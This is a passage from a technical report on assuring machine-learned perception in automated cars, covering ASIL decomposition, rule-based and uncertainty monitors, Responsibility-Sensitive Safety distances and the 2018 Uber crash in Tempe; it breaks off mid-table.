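The most attractive allocation for Goal 1 assigns all the difficult requirements to the monitor. The obstacle network is rated QM(D), and the monitor, a conventional program rated D(D), intervenes when the network is wrong. Engineers can then retrain the network without revisiting the ASIL D work, although they still have to renew the evidence that ISO 21448 requires.

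Koopman and Wagner (2016) made an influential case for this kind of design in *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*. They listed five areas in which autonomous vehicles strain the V model, including algorithms that learn from examples and the absence of a driver who can step in. They proposed, among other solutions, a monitor/actuator pair, in which one module performs the complex function and a simpler one checks it. They accepted that certifying the complex algorithms remained a significant challenge, but thought it feasible to design the system so that existing software safety methods would be enough, because those methods would apply to the simpler module.

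*Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (Morikawa and Matsubara, 2020) describes, in the terms of the standards, a monitor that examines the learned component's output or feedback from the actuators. If the monitor detects danger, it either stops the component or substitutes a safe value. Engineers first analyse the common-cause and cascading failures between the learned component and the monitor and remove the root causes. They can then treat the learned component as not safety-related, and they develop the monitor to the ASIL that the learned component originally had.

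The argument works well when engineers can define the danger without understanding the scene. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from BMW and its partners. A driver cannot control a lane-keeping system that steers with extreme force, even with both hands on the wheel, so preventing such steering is an ASIL D requirement. A simple limit on the steering force meets this requirement without complex perception. The system can still drift gently out of the lane, but an attentive driver can correct that, so the remaining requirement is usually rated QM. The carmaker can then use road testing to show an acceptable failure rate, such as one failure in 1,000 hours.

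Goal 1 has no such limit. The network's report of an empty lane looks the same whether the lane is empty or a stopped lorry is in it. A program that reads only the network's output can detect that the output has frozen, but not that the network has missed a lorry. Morikawa and Matsubara's safe value does not help either, because Goals 1 and 2 conflict and no fixed output is safe for both.

Imagining the car without the network is a useful way to check whether the monitor meets the original requirement by itself. If it does, the car should still brake for the lorry. The monitor would have to find the lorry within the 2.4 seconds available in the earlier example, using its own view of the road, which would make it an obstacle detector developed to ASIL D. If only a learned model can detect obstacles well enough, no conventional program can fill this role, and a learned monitor at D(D) brings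 back the problem the split was meant to solve.

BMW's framework has the same problem. In its simplified example, a Comfort Channel handles normal driving and is not safety-critical, because a separate emergency-braking mechanism acts whenever the Comfort Channel does not respond sufficiently. This is equivalent to putting a low-rated function under a highly rated monitor. But the emergency mechanism also has to detect obstacles, and Werling and colleagues use neural networks for that. The split therefore lowers the safety requirement on the software that makes the ride smooth, but the learned perception must still meet the full requirement.

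Jackson, Richmond and colleagues (2021) also wanted a small runtime monitor that people could trust, but they tried to avoid the need for a second perception system because they saw complex perception as an obstacle to verifying the monitor. In their design, which Chow, Richmond and colleagues also describe in *certified control*, the monitor does no perception of its own. The main controller must gather evidence that it cannot forge, for example from cryptographically protected sensors, and the monitor checks that evidence.

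For the motorway car, this would replace the task of finding the lorry with the task of checking measurements that are supposed to show a free lane. The second task is easier, and engineers might be able to write its rules by hand. They would still have to show that a lane with an obstacle in it can never pass the check and that an empty lane nearly always does, because rejecting an empty lane makes the car brake needlessly, which Goal 2 forbids.

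To support this allocation, a team can specify a small monitor, review its code line by line, test it to ASIL D, and give it its own computer and power supply. But the team probably cannot show that, without the network, the monitor would be enough at 120 km/h for every kind of obstacle.

### Two learned channels at B(D)

The second allocation assumes that obstacle detection needs learning, so it uses two networks, for instance one trained on camera images and one on lidar data (distances measured with laser pulses). Both are rated B(D), and the car brakes if either reports an obstacle. Each network is meant to do the whole task, so this seems at first to fit the definition better than a monitor does.

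It is unclear what "satisfy the original requirement" means for a component that sometimes misses obstacles. Suppose each network misses one obstacle in 1,000 and the misses are independent, so together they miss one in a million. If a bug disables one network in some cars without warning the driver, those cars miss one obstacle in 1,000, a thousand times as many. A split to ASIL B relaxes the precautions against this kind of bug because the other element is supposed to satisfy the requirement alone, but the combined figure of one in a million does not show that it can.

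Werling and colleagues reach the same conclusion for their emergency-braking mechanism, which has a radar, a camera and a lidar channel. They agree that the redundancy stops a software error in one channel from affecting the car's reaction, which ought to justify a lower ASIL. But clause 5.4.4 requires each channel to meet the initial requirement by itself, and none is certain to do so, so the channels keep their original ASIL. In their example that is only ASIL B, because the situation is fairly rare. The same reading would leave both networks at ASIL D for Goal 1.

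This may be too strict. Conventional radar also misses obstacles, and no sensor could pass if the clause demanded perfection. ISO also excludes nominal performance from the scope of Part 9. On a more lenient reading, a network complies if it meets its specified detection rate, and the remaining misses fall under ISO 21448. This reading has some merit, but the specified rate would have to be acceptable for the car with a single network working. Werling and colleagues calculate such a rate for a car that has to avoid a vehicle stopped partly in its lane, and get at most five failures in ten million encounters. Demonstrating that directly would take about two million encounters without a failure, and a team that could do so for one network would have little need for the second.

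Redundancy does make the evidence for the whole system much cheaper. In another of the BMW team's examples, three sensors watch for pedestrians and the car brakes when at least two detect one. In 1,000 representative encounters, the sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians. The team does not take the first sensor to be perfect, since it might simply have been lucky, and estimates the three miss rates at 1, 2 and 3 in 1,002. The car fails to brake when two sensors miss together, so adding the products of each pair gives

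(1×2 + 1×3 + 2×3) / 1,002² ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵

after a negligible correction for encounters in which all three miss. Testing the system as a single unit would take about 100,000 successful stops to reach the same estimate, a hundred times as many encounters. The calculation assumes that the sensors fail independently. It is good evidence about how the three perform together, and it also shows why decomposition is so hard to justify here, because each sensor taken alone is far worse than the system.

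If either of two networks can trigger the brakes, a false detection by either is enough to stop the car in front of the heavy lorry. The networks are redundant for Goal 1 but not for Goal 2. Each must therefore meet the full ASIL C requirement against false detections, which makes both networks ASIL C even if the split for Goal 1 is valid.

If both networks had to agree, a single miss would instead prevent braking. A two-out-of-three vote among three channels, as in the BMW example, protects against one miss and against one false detection. By the arithmetic alone, three networks at B(D) would be enough for both goals, because any two of them add up to D. Three elements at B(D), A(D) and A(D) would not be enough, although that is a permitted split of ASIL D, because the two at A(D) could miss the lorry together. However, the rule also requires each channel to satisfy the requirement by itself,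 and it is hard to see how a channel can do that if it cannot brake the car without a second one.

Morikawa and Matsubara also consider redundant learned components, and suggest using at least three that differ in their inputs, or in their models, training data and development teams. The standard generally counts a hardware failure as safe if it needs three or more independent faults, and by analogy they think wrong outputs from three networks could possibly count in the same way. The analogy is weak, because hardware faults occur at random times while all three networks receive a difficult scene at once. However, they know of no method other than decomposition that lowers the ASIL after the hazard analysis, so each network may still need measures at the original level.

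Much of the work for two learned channels is feasible. Teams can use different sensors, collect separate training data, and measure how often both networks miss the same obstacle. They also have to say what ASIL B means for each network, and no graded list of methods exists for that. The lower ASIL remains the weakest part of the argument. Werling and colleagues suggest that a numerical analysis of how software faults and performance limits interact could settle whether a split is justified, but the industry would first have to agree on the assumptions, perhaps in a revised standard. ISO has had Part 9 marked for revision since July 2024.

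### A camera network beside a conventional radar

In the third allocation, a learned camera channel and a conventional radar channel each carry ASIL B(D). The radar measures the distance and speed of objects from radio echoes. Explicitly programmed software then groups the echoes, tracks them over time and requests braking if an object is in the car's path.

The radar in this pair can be developed with conventional methods. An engineer can specify that it must detect a reflector of a given strength at 150 metres, trace that requirement to the code and use the ASIL B methods of Part 6 as written. The argument for independence also starts out stronger than it would with two networks, because the channels rely on different physics and only one of them was trained on data. The camera network still needs its own argument for ASIL B, under ISO/PAS 8800.

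Removing one channel at a time shows where the pair falls short. Without the camera, the radar should still brake reliably for a slower car ahead, but the stopped lorry is harder. Bridges, signs and crash barriers are also stationary, and a conventional radar with coarse resolution has trouble telling their echoes from those of a vehicle in the lane. Many designs therefore give echoes from stationary objects little weight. If the software ignores them, it misses the lorry, but if it brakes for all of them, the car stops under bridges and violates Goal 2. Other obstacles, such as a wooden pallet or a tyre, may reflect too little to stand out.

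The split can lower the camera network's ASIL only if the radar can handle every obstacle that Goal 1 covers. If only the camera can recognise a pallet, its ability to cover what the radar misses helps the car, but there is no redundancy for pallets, and the requirement to brake for them stays with the camera at ASIL D. A team could divide Goal 1 by type of obstacle and assign B(D) to both channels for moving vehicles, which both can handle. The camera network would still carry the undivided ASIL D requirement for all other obstacles, so the whole network would stay at ASIL D.

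The team can change the product's definition to bring the goal closer to what the radar can do. Werling and colleagues observe that changing the definition usually reduces risk more than any other measure. BMW's first Level 3 system drives only in motorway traffic jams, at up to 60 km/h. At that speed, with the same braking of 8 m/s², a car needs about 17 metres to stop instead of 70, so a sensor has to recognise obstacles over a much shorter range. There is also usually a vehicle in front, and a conventional radar tracks a moving vehicle well.

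Stationary obstacles still occur at lower speeds, though. In the BMW team's example of the partly blocked lane, which is set in such a traffic jam, the vehicle ahead steers around one that has stopped between lanes, and the automated car suddenly has to deal with the stopped vehicle. The example assumes that this happens once every 50 hours of operation.

This allocation seems the most promising of the three for a slow system with a narrow task, because engineers can test whether the radar is sufficient on its own. They would switch off the camera channel, place obstacles of every relevant kind in front of the car and see whether it stops, then repeat the trials with the radar channel off. For the motorway system at 120 km/h, a conventional radar of this kind would probably fail the test with the camera off.

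### An ASIL B monitor for an ASIL D function

Yang and Wang (2025), in *Taming Silent Failures*, present FAME, a framework that generates small monitors from formally written rules and runs them beside an AI component. They suggest pairing a complex component "responsible for an ASIL D function" with a verified way of reaching a safe state and a simpler monitor that engineers could verify to a lower level, such as ASIL B. They say this aligns perfectly with ASIL decomposition and gives engineers a clear path to certification.

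The proposal does not state what level remains for the AI component, but the table of splits determines it. A monitor at B(D) can only be paired with another element at B(D), so the AI component would need its own ASIL B argument. It would also have to satisfy the ASIL D requirement without the monitor's help. Leaving the AI component at QM(D) would require a monitor at D(D), and leaving it at A(D) would require one at C(D). A QM component with an ASIL B monitor could serve at most an ASIL B goal.

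Both elements depend on the safe-state mechanism to stop the car, so it must still meet ASIL D. It cannot act on a danger that neither element has detected.

Yang and Wang might have meant something other than decomposition, since they also write that the monitor provides "diagnostic coverage" by detecting failures of the AI component. ISO 26262 uses that term for the share of a hardware element's failure rate that safety mechanisms detect or control. A monitor can detect failures without any decomposition, but the AI component then remains at ASIL D.

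Each element must suffice alone, and this condition is a more serious problem for the claim than the ASIL letters. In Yang and Wang's simulated test, the rule applied to objects that the network had already classified as pedestrians. The monitor caught 29 of 31 failures and missed the other two because the network had confidently classified the pedestrian as something else, such as a statue. This monitor could not suffice alone, because without the network it would have nothing to check.

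Developing the monitor to ASIL D looks feasible, since it used under a megabyte of memory and less than 0.1 per cent of the processor time the network needed. This would make the ASILs add up to D, with a QM(D) model and a D(D) monitor. But however well it is coded, a monitor that gets its pedestrian detections only from the network cannot brake for a pedestrian the network has never reported.

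## Monitors that check outputs against explicit rules

The simplest monitors are conventional programs that check a learned component's output against rules written by engineers. *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) notes that ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 both suggest monitoring functions, which in ordinary software apply rules to detect transient hardware errors, crashed programs and departures from the intended operating conditions.

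A monitor repeats the same few steps many times a second. In the motorway system, it would first read the car's speed and the network's list of objects, each with a class, position and confidence score. It would then check these values against a rule, for example that the car must keep a certain distance from the vehicle ahead. The result is usually "satisfied" or "violated", though some monitors also compute how close the values came to the limit. If the rule is violated, the monitor triggers a reaction that engineers chose in advance, such as discarding the output, switching to a simpler program or braking.

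These steps use up part of the fault-tolerant time interval. In the earlier example of the stopped lorry, braking had to begin within 2.4 seconds. If the monitor waits for ten bad frames in a row from a camera that delivers ten frames a second, detecting the fault takes one of those seconds, during which the vehicle travels 33 metres.

A monitor can also check more than the network's output. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2020) recommends monitors that observe both the vehicle and its environment, so that engineers need to trust the learned component less. The safety-argument templates that Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote for Dstl, a British defence laboratory, divide the monitor into separate guards for the environment, the system's health and the system's behaviour.

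### Range checks, plausibility checks and rules about time

A range check rejects values that cannot be right, like the height limit for pedestrians described earlier. A plausibility check compares values with each other. If the network places a lorry 100 metres ahead and a tenth of a second later places it 60 metres ahead, the lorry would have to be approaching at 400 metres per second, so at least one of the positions is wrong. A similar check can detect a frozen output, because the positions of moving objects should change from frame to frame. But no check on the output alone, including these, can reject a false report of an empty lane.

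Other rules cover a sequence of outputs. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2025), a survey of such monitors, describes one by Kang and colleagues that looks for flickering, because an object should not keep appearing and disappearing in successive video frames. Harper and colleagues translated clauses of the official highway code into logical statements that a program can check.

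Engineers often write rules about time in *signal temporal logic*, a notation for how measured quantities may change. Yang and Wang, whose FAME framework generates monitors from such rules, give this example:

G((dist < 30 ∧ is_ped) ⇒ F[0, 0.1](conf > 0.8))

G means "always", and F[0, 0.1] means "at some point within the next 0.1 seconds". Whenever the detector reports a pedestrian less than 30 metres away, its confidence score must therefore exceed 0.8 within a tenth of a second. A program can test this rule, but it can't test a requirement like "detect pedestrians reliably". The time limit keeps the monitor small, since it only has to store values from the last tenth of a second. Engineers can also use the notation to calculate a margin. A score of 0.85 satisfies the rule by 0.05, and they could have the car react when the margin shrinks, before the rule is violated.

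The REDriver monitor, cited in *EvoEye* (2026), applies the same notation, signal temporal logic, to the car's planned path. *EvoEye* notes that such methods are easy to interpret but depend on safety properties defined in advance.

### A minimum following distance

The best-known limit on planned motion is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, developed at the driver-assistance company Mobileye. It turns the legal duty of care into formulas. The first of its five common-sense rules is not to hit anyone from behind, and for two vehicles travelling in the same direction it gives a minimum safe distance:

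d_min = [ v_r ρ + ½ a_max,accel ρ² + (v_r + ρ a_max,accel)² / (2 a_min,brake) − v_f² / (2 a_max,brake) ]₊

The plus sign after the bracket means that a negative result counts as zero. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the parameters, so the values below, for the motorway car following a moving lorry, are only illustrative.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| v_r | Speed of the rear vehicle | 120 km/h (33.3 m/s) |
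| v_f | Speed of the front vehicle | 80 km/h (22.2 m/s) |
| ρ | Response time before the rear vehicle brakes | 0.5 s |
| a_max,accel | Strongest acceleration of the rear vehicle during the response time | 2 m/s² |
| a_min,brake | Weakest braking of the rear vehicle after the response time | 6 m/s² |
| a_max,brake | Strongest braking of the front vehicle | 8 m/s² |

The first two terms give the distance the car covers during its response time, on the pessimistic assumption that it is still accelerating. The third is its braking distance, and the last is the distance the lorry covers while braking as hard as it can. In metres, this comes to

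16.7 + 0.3 + 98.2 − 30.9 = 84.3

so the car should stay at least 84 metres behind the lorry. If the gap becomes smaller, RSS calls the situation dangerous and prescribes a response. The car may accelerate by no more than 2 m/s² during the response time, and must then brake by at least 6 m/s² until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car following this rule never hits the vehicle ahead, provided that vehicle does not reverse or brake harder than assumed. A lorry close by in the next lane does not trigger the response, because, as *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) explains, a situation is dangerous only if the sideways distance is too small as well.

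The proof depends on the parameters. If the lorry could stop instantly, the last term would disappear and the car would need 115 metres, the same as for a lorry already standing still. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that assuming this of every vehicle would not allow a normal flow of traffic. If ice reduced the car's guaranteed braking to 2 m/s², the braking term alone would grow from 98 to 295 metres. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) argues that people will not want a car that assumes the worst case everywhere, and suggests dividing the operating conditions into small regions with strict bounds, each with its own proof.

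RSS also differs from ISO 26262 in that its main purpose is to exclude responsibility for a crash, not to argue that no unreasonable risk remains (*On Assumptions with Respect to Occlusions in Urban Environments*, 2023). A car that obeys the rule and hits a lorry braking at 9 m/s² may not be to blame under RSS, but its passengers could still be hurt, and the safety case must account for that.

### The right formula with the wrong positions

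The formula assumes that the lorry's measured position and speed are correct. Ferreira and colleagues observe that traditional monitors often assume reliable perception too. This is a poor assumption in a car with a learned detector because, as *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) notes, neural networks are a large source of error in the values that RSS needs.

Suppose the lorry is standing still, but the perception software reports it as moving at 80 km/h. The monitor then calculates a minimum safe distance of 84 metres instead of 115. The car starts to respond at 84 metres and covers 17 metres in the half-second before it brakes. With the assumed braking of 6 m/s², it hits the lorry at about 62 km/h. Even full braking at 8 m/s² would not quite stop it in time.

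If the detector misses the lorry completely, the monitor does not intervene. RSS calculates a separate acceleration limit for each other vehicle and applies the strictest. A lorry missing from the object list produces no limit, so the check passes.

Two methods handle small errors well. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) describes adding distance to the calculation in case the sensors are slightly off. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) covers a more formal version, in which the perception system gives a pedestrian's position as an interval, such as 29 to 31 metres with 95 per cent confidence. The car may then take only actions that are safe for every position in the interval, so the probability that the action is safe is at least 95 per cent. Both methods need a detection to start from, so neither helps when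 the system fails to report a pedestrian.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues did not intend RSS to solve this problem. They treat perception separately and call for at least two independent subsystems able to detect any object. A monitor for Goal 1 likewise needs trustworthy perception of its own, which is easy to provide for some machines. Ferreira and colleagues give the example of a mobile factory robot, where a monitor can compare the robot's braking distance with the distance to any obstacle a laser senses. But a car that stopped for everything a laser sensed would hardly be usable on a road, and the laser signal alone does not distinguish a pedestrian from a moving vehicle.

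Some monitors therefore look for disagreement between several views of the road. Ramanagopal and colleagues, also covered in the survey, ran a detector on images from two cameras and treated inconsistent results as a sign that it had missed something. The monitor in *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) compares object lists from several AI perception models within a zone that grows with the car's speed and follows its steering. A majority of the models must confirm each object in the zone, and the monitor raises a flag if their results differ by more than the tolerances from the hazard analysis. This could catch a lorry that one model misses and the others report. The comparison rule is simple enough to verify, but its inputs come from learned models, so the monitor cannot detect a lorry that they all miss.

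### FAME in a simulator

Yang and Wang tested a monitor that uses only a detector's output. The detector was YOLOv4, a neural network that finds objects in camera images, and they used it on a car in the CARLA driving simulator. Their rule covered any object classified as a pedestrian within a cone reaching 30 metres ahead. While the object remained in the cone, its confidence score had to be above 0.8 in at least 90 per cent of frames. Software then generated the monitor, a C++ program, from this rule.

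The test had 200 scenarios. Half were ordinary drives with clear visibility, normal traffic and pedestrians on various paths. For the other half, Yang and Wang chose conditions known to be difficult for neural networks. They varied the rain, fog and angle of the sun, and partly hid pedestrians behind street furniture.

| Scenarios | Runs | Detector failures | Monitor's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100 | Performed with "99% reliability" | No false alarms |
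| Difficult | 100 | 31 runs | Detected 29 of the 31 |

Two of the failures that the monitor detected involved pedestrians. In one, a mailbox hid up to 40 per cent of a pedestrian, and the confidence score fell from 0.95 to 0.6 for three frames before recovering. In the other, the car turned a corner into a low sun, and the detector lost a pedestrian for 12 frames in a row. The monitor raised an alarm because it had been tracking the pedestrian, who disappeared from the output at close range without leaving the cone.

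The second case is more impressive because the pedestrian was missing from the output when the alarm came. But the monitor could detect the disappearance only because the detector had reported the pedestrian earlier. If the pedestrian had first come into view during the glare, the monitor would have had no track to follow and no rule to apply. *TRIM* (2026) calls such a failure silent because the path-planning software receives no explicit sign that an object is missing.

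The monitor's two misses were pedestrians that the detector had mislabelled as something else, such as a statue, so the rule never applied to them. Yang and Wang call this a gap in the specification and propose a new rule that the detector must never label a real pedestrian "statue". That rule works in a simulator, which records what every figure really is. On the road, the monitor would need another source to identify the supposed statue as a person, and would then no longer rely only on the detector's output.

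The detection rate of 93.5 per cent is high partly because Yang and Wang counted failures using the same requirement that the monitor checks. The mailbox case counted as a failure although the detector never completely lost the pedestrian, and Yang and Wang do not say how many of the 29 detected failures were similar dips in confidence. The sample is also small. With 29 of 31 failures detected, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 79 to 99 per cent, even for scenarios exactly like these. They acknowledge that the results cover one simulator, one type of model and one family of rules, and that FAME is "only as good as its specifications".

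### What 100 clean runs can show

A monitor that raises no false alarm in 100 runs may still have a false-alarm rate above zero. If the true rate were 3.6 per cent per run, the chance of 100 runs without a false alarm would be about 0.964¹⁰⁰, or roughly 2.5 per cent. Yang and Wang therefore give a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0 to 3.6 per cent, which they call strong evidence that the monitor is reliable in ordinary conditions.

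This is weak evidence that the monitor would raise few false alarms on the road. If each run represented one minute of driving, a rate of 3.6 per cent would mean about two false alarms an hour. The monitor may do better than this, but the test does not rule out a rate that high. Yang and Wang give no false-alarm figure for the 69 difficult runs in which the detector met the requirement. Rain and glare make confidence scores fluctuate, so false alarms seem more likely in those runs than on a clear day.

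A much lower rate could still be a problem in a large fleet. The million cars in the earlier example drive 400 million hours a year. If each braked hard without cause once in 10,000 hours, the fleet would have 40,000 such events a year. A team would need about 30,000 hours of driving without a false alarm to show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below even one in 10,000 hours.

### Why a detection rate is not diagnostic coverage

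Yang and Wang claim "diagnostic coverage" for their monitor, but the standard uses that term only for hardware failure rates (2011 definition, reproduced in Semiconductor Engineering's *ISO 26262*). Guidance on evaluating diagnostic coverage was in Annex D of the hardware part (contents list, ISO 2011).

Suppose a memory chip has a failure rate of 100 FIT and an error-checking circuit detects faults that account for 99 FIT. The diagnostic coverage is 99 per cent, and the remaining 1 FIT counts towards the hardware target for the safety goal. This calculation works because engineers have estimated how often each kind of fault occurs.

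FAME's result is a share of test scenarios, and the researchers chose the scenarios. Ferreira and colleagues list this measure under its usual name, *recall*, which is the proportion of invalid outputs that a monitor rejects. Recall depends on the mix of test cases. If the test had included ten more pedestrians mislabelled as statues, the same monitor would have detected 29 of 41 failures, or 71 per cent. Converting either figure into a rate per hour requires knowing how often glare, fog and statue-like pedestrians occur on real roads and how often the detector fails in each case.

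The failures also differ in kind, since an insufficient obstacle detection rate falls under ISO 21448 (*STEAM & MoSAFE*, 2023). A rule-based monitor can still have diagnostic coverage in the ISO 26262 sense. If it detects that a hardware fault has frozen the network's output, engineers can count that fault's rate as covered. They would then report this coverage separately from the share of missed pedestrians that the monitor catches.

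### A false alarm is a hazard too

A monitor that can brake the car can also violate Goal 2, so the ASIL C requirement against needless braking applies to the monitor as well as the network. Yang and Wang give sudden braking on a clear highway as an example of a hazardous false alarm, and Ferreira and colleagues warn that emergency braking, a common reaction to an alarm, might not be safe there.

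Catching more failures usually means accepting more false alarms. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) tested monitors on models that write out their reasoning before producing a planned path. Existing safety monitors, which ignore the written reasoning, flagged zero to four of the nine unsafe paths. New monitors that check whether the path agrees with the reasoning did better, and one group flagged five or six. But that group also raised 28 to 44 false alarms on 91 safe paths, and a more accurate group, which took account of the lanes, still raised 18 to 38. Nine unsafe paths are too few for a precise comparison, but these false-alarm rates are too high for any carmaker to let such a monitor apply the brakes by itself.

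Engineers can reduce false alarms by raising a threshold or by making the monitor wait until a violation has persisted for a while. Waiting helps because many false detections disappear within a few frames, but it leaves less distance to brake when the danger is real.

### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test vehicle from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The vehicle, a modified Volvo SUV, was driving itself at about 70 km/h with an operator behind the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the events in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

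| Time before impact | What the system did |
|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Radar detected the woman, and the system classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 s | The classification changed repeatedly between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 s | The system classified her as a bicycle, not on the car's path |
| 1.2 s | It placed the bicycle in the car's path, recognised an emergency and began to suppress braking |
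| 0.2 s | Suppression ended, and the system sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 s | The operator took the steering wheel, at 63 km/h |

The system discarded an object's tracking history whenever the object's classification changed, so it kept treating the woman as a new object and never predicted her path correctly. It also was not designed to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

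Uber's engineers deliberately included the one-second suppression because they were concerned that false alarms would cause unnecessary extreme manoeuvres. When avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s², or a faster build-up of braking than 5 m/s³, the system waited while it checked the hazard and the operator had a chance to take over. It did not alert the operator when the wait began. If a crash was still avoidable afterwards, the system would brake up to its limits; otherwise it would only slow down gradually, because the design did not allow hard braking merely to soften an impact.

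The delay made the system less safe, but removing it would probably not have prevented this crash. The car was about 22 metres away when the system recognised the emergency. Braking at 7 m/s² from that moment would have reduced the impact speed to just under 30 km/h if the brakes had acted at once. With the limit on how quickly braking could build up, the impact speed would have been roughly 50 km/h.

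A rule that triggered braking when an object's classification kept changing might have helped more, because the classification had changed several times by 2.7 seconds before impact. The car was then more than 50 metres away and could have stopped in about 42 metres, even with the slow build-up of braking. But Uber might not have been able to use such a rule, because hard-to-classify objects beside the road might also change class repeatedly, and the car would have braked for many of them.

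The Volvo had its own emergency braking system, with radar and a camera, which turned off automatically whenever Uber's system was driving. The two companies told investigators that this was because the two systems' radars operated on the same frequencies and were likely to misinterpret each other's signals. The brake module also had no way to decide which system should have priority if both sent commands. In simulations by Volvo, its system avoided the woman in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and reduced the impact speed to below 16 km/h in the other three. The simulations assumed ideal sensors, but when Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course, the standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

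The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It also found that Uber had removed a layer of safety redundancy by turning off Volvo's system without fully replacing its capabilities. Volvo's system was a second element with its own sensors, which a monitor needs to react to something the main system has misjudged.

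Uber later kept Volvo's system active, moved its own radars to another frequency and worked with Volvo on rules for which braking command takes priority. It also gradually reduced the suppression period and then removed it, and allowed hard braking to soften an unavoidable impact. The company reported no increase in false alarms, but by then it was testing only on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 40 km/h.

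## Monitors that judge whether the model can handle an input

A rule can check the objects that a network reports, but it cannot check a lorry that the network missed. Some monitors instead estimate whether the network is likely to be wrong on the current image, for instance because fog or low sun makes it unlike the training images. They can do this without finding the lorry themselves. They compute a score from the image, the network's output or values inside the network. If the score falls on the wrong side of a threshold, they reject the output and trigger a reaction.

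### Reconstruction error

*Out-of-distribution detection* looks for inputs that differ from the training data. Ferreira and colleagues' examples include fog, an overturned truck, pedestrians in winter clothes when all the training images were taken in summer, and a dog on the road in front of a network that has no class for dogs.

The simplest case uses an *autoencoder*, a network that compresses an image into a much smaller set of numbers and then rebuilds the image from them. Because developers train it only on ordinary images, it usually rebuilds familiar scenes well and strange ones badly. The monitor measures the difference as a mean squared error:

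E = (1/N) Σ (x_i − x̂_i)²

N is the number of pixel values, x_i is an original value and x̂_i is the rebuilt one. Developers set the threshold by computing E for ordinary images held back from training and choosing a value higher than nearly all of the results.

A small object barely changes the reconstruction error averaged over a whole image. A wooden pallet that fills 1 per cent of the image affects only 1 per cent of the terms in the average. The autoencoder is also separate from the detector and, as Ferreira and colleagues note, two networks can learn different features from the same data. The autoencoder may therefore accurately reconstruct an image that the detector gets wrong.

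### Uncertainty estimates

A network that classifies objects produces a raw score for each class, and the softmax function turns these scores into positive numbers that add up to one. With two classes, raw scores of 6 for "lorry" and 2 for "bridge" give "lorry" a softmax value of e⁶/(e⁶ + e²), or about 0.98. The most basic monitor rejects the output when the highest softmax value is below a threshold.

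Softmax depends only on the difference between the scores, so low raw scores of −1 and −5 give the same 98 per cent as 6 and 2. The *energy score* also reflects how high the scores are, because it is the logarithm of the sum of their exponentials. For 6 and 2 it is ln(e⁶ + e²), or about 6.0, and for −1 and −5 it is about −1.0.

Other methods measure how much several versions of a network disagree. An ensemble consists of separately trained networks. *Monte Carlo dropout* runs one network repeatedly on the same image, with a random selection of its units switched off each time. Both methods take time because they need several runs per image. At 22 milliseconds per run, 20 runs in succession take 0.44 seconds, during which a car at 120 km/h travels 15 metres. Ferreira and colleagues say that an accurate uncertainty estimate would in theory be all a monitor needs. However, they say that methods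 with proven accuracy are too slow for real-time use, and that faster approximations are either still too slow or not reliable enough.

Researchers often set the threshold so that the monitor accepts 95 per cent of correct outputs. At ten camera images a second, such a monitor would wrongly reject one output every two seconds on average.

These methods miss errors that the network makes with high confidence. A detector also outputs scores only for the objects it reports, so if it reports an empty lane, there is no score to check unless engineers keep the low-scoring detections that the software normally discards.

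### Checks on internal activations

Each layer of a network produces a list of numbers, called activations, for each image. An activation check compares them with activations recorded on the training images. In the *box* method, developers record the smallest and largest value of each activation. If one activation ranged from 0.2 to 0.9 and another from 1.5 to 4.0, the two ranges form a rectangle, and a new image with the values 0.5 and 6.2 falls outside it. Real layers have many more activations, so the box has more dimensions. Developers often sort the recordings into groups and draw a box around each group, because one large box would include many combinations of values that don't appear in the recordings. The edges of the boxes are the thresholds.

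Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) found in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that monitors work better if developers first remove the training images that the network gets wrong. Otherwise the monitor treats the activations behind those errors as normal and accepts similar errors later.

An activation check misses any error whose activations look ordinary. Its result also depends on which layer developers choose to monitor. Ferreira and colleagues found no agreed guidance on this choice, because different layers and methods work best on different data.

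Aviation researchers are working on a more targeted version. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency distinguishes between monitoring the input, the output and the "situation representation", the network's internal description of the scene. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes a check on this representation. Researchers first establish which internal features the final stage of a landing network relies on. If these features are absent, the monitor discards the prediction, even if the image looks valid and the output has high confidence.

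### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs

Guérin and colleagues argue that much of the research tests monitors on the wrong task. Out-of-distribution detection asks whether an image resembles the training data, but safety depends on whether the network's answer is correct. They define the *model scope* as the set of inputs on which the network f gives the true answer Ω:

D_f = { x : f(x) = Ω(x) }

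A good monitor should reject everything outside this set. The set differs between networks, even those with the same training data.

They illustrate the difference with a network that sorts small photographs into ten classes. It was right on 93.7 per cent of the original test images. When they brightened the images by a factor of two, accuracy fell to 80.4 per cent, and at factors of three and four it fell to 55.2 and 37.9 per cent. Suppose a monitor perfectly separates 1,000 original images from 1,000 images brightened by a factor of two:

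| Images | Network right | Network wrong | Monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
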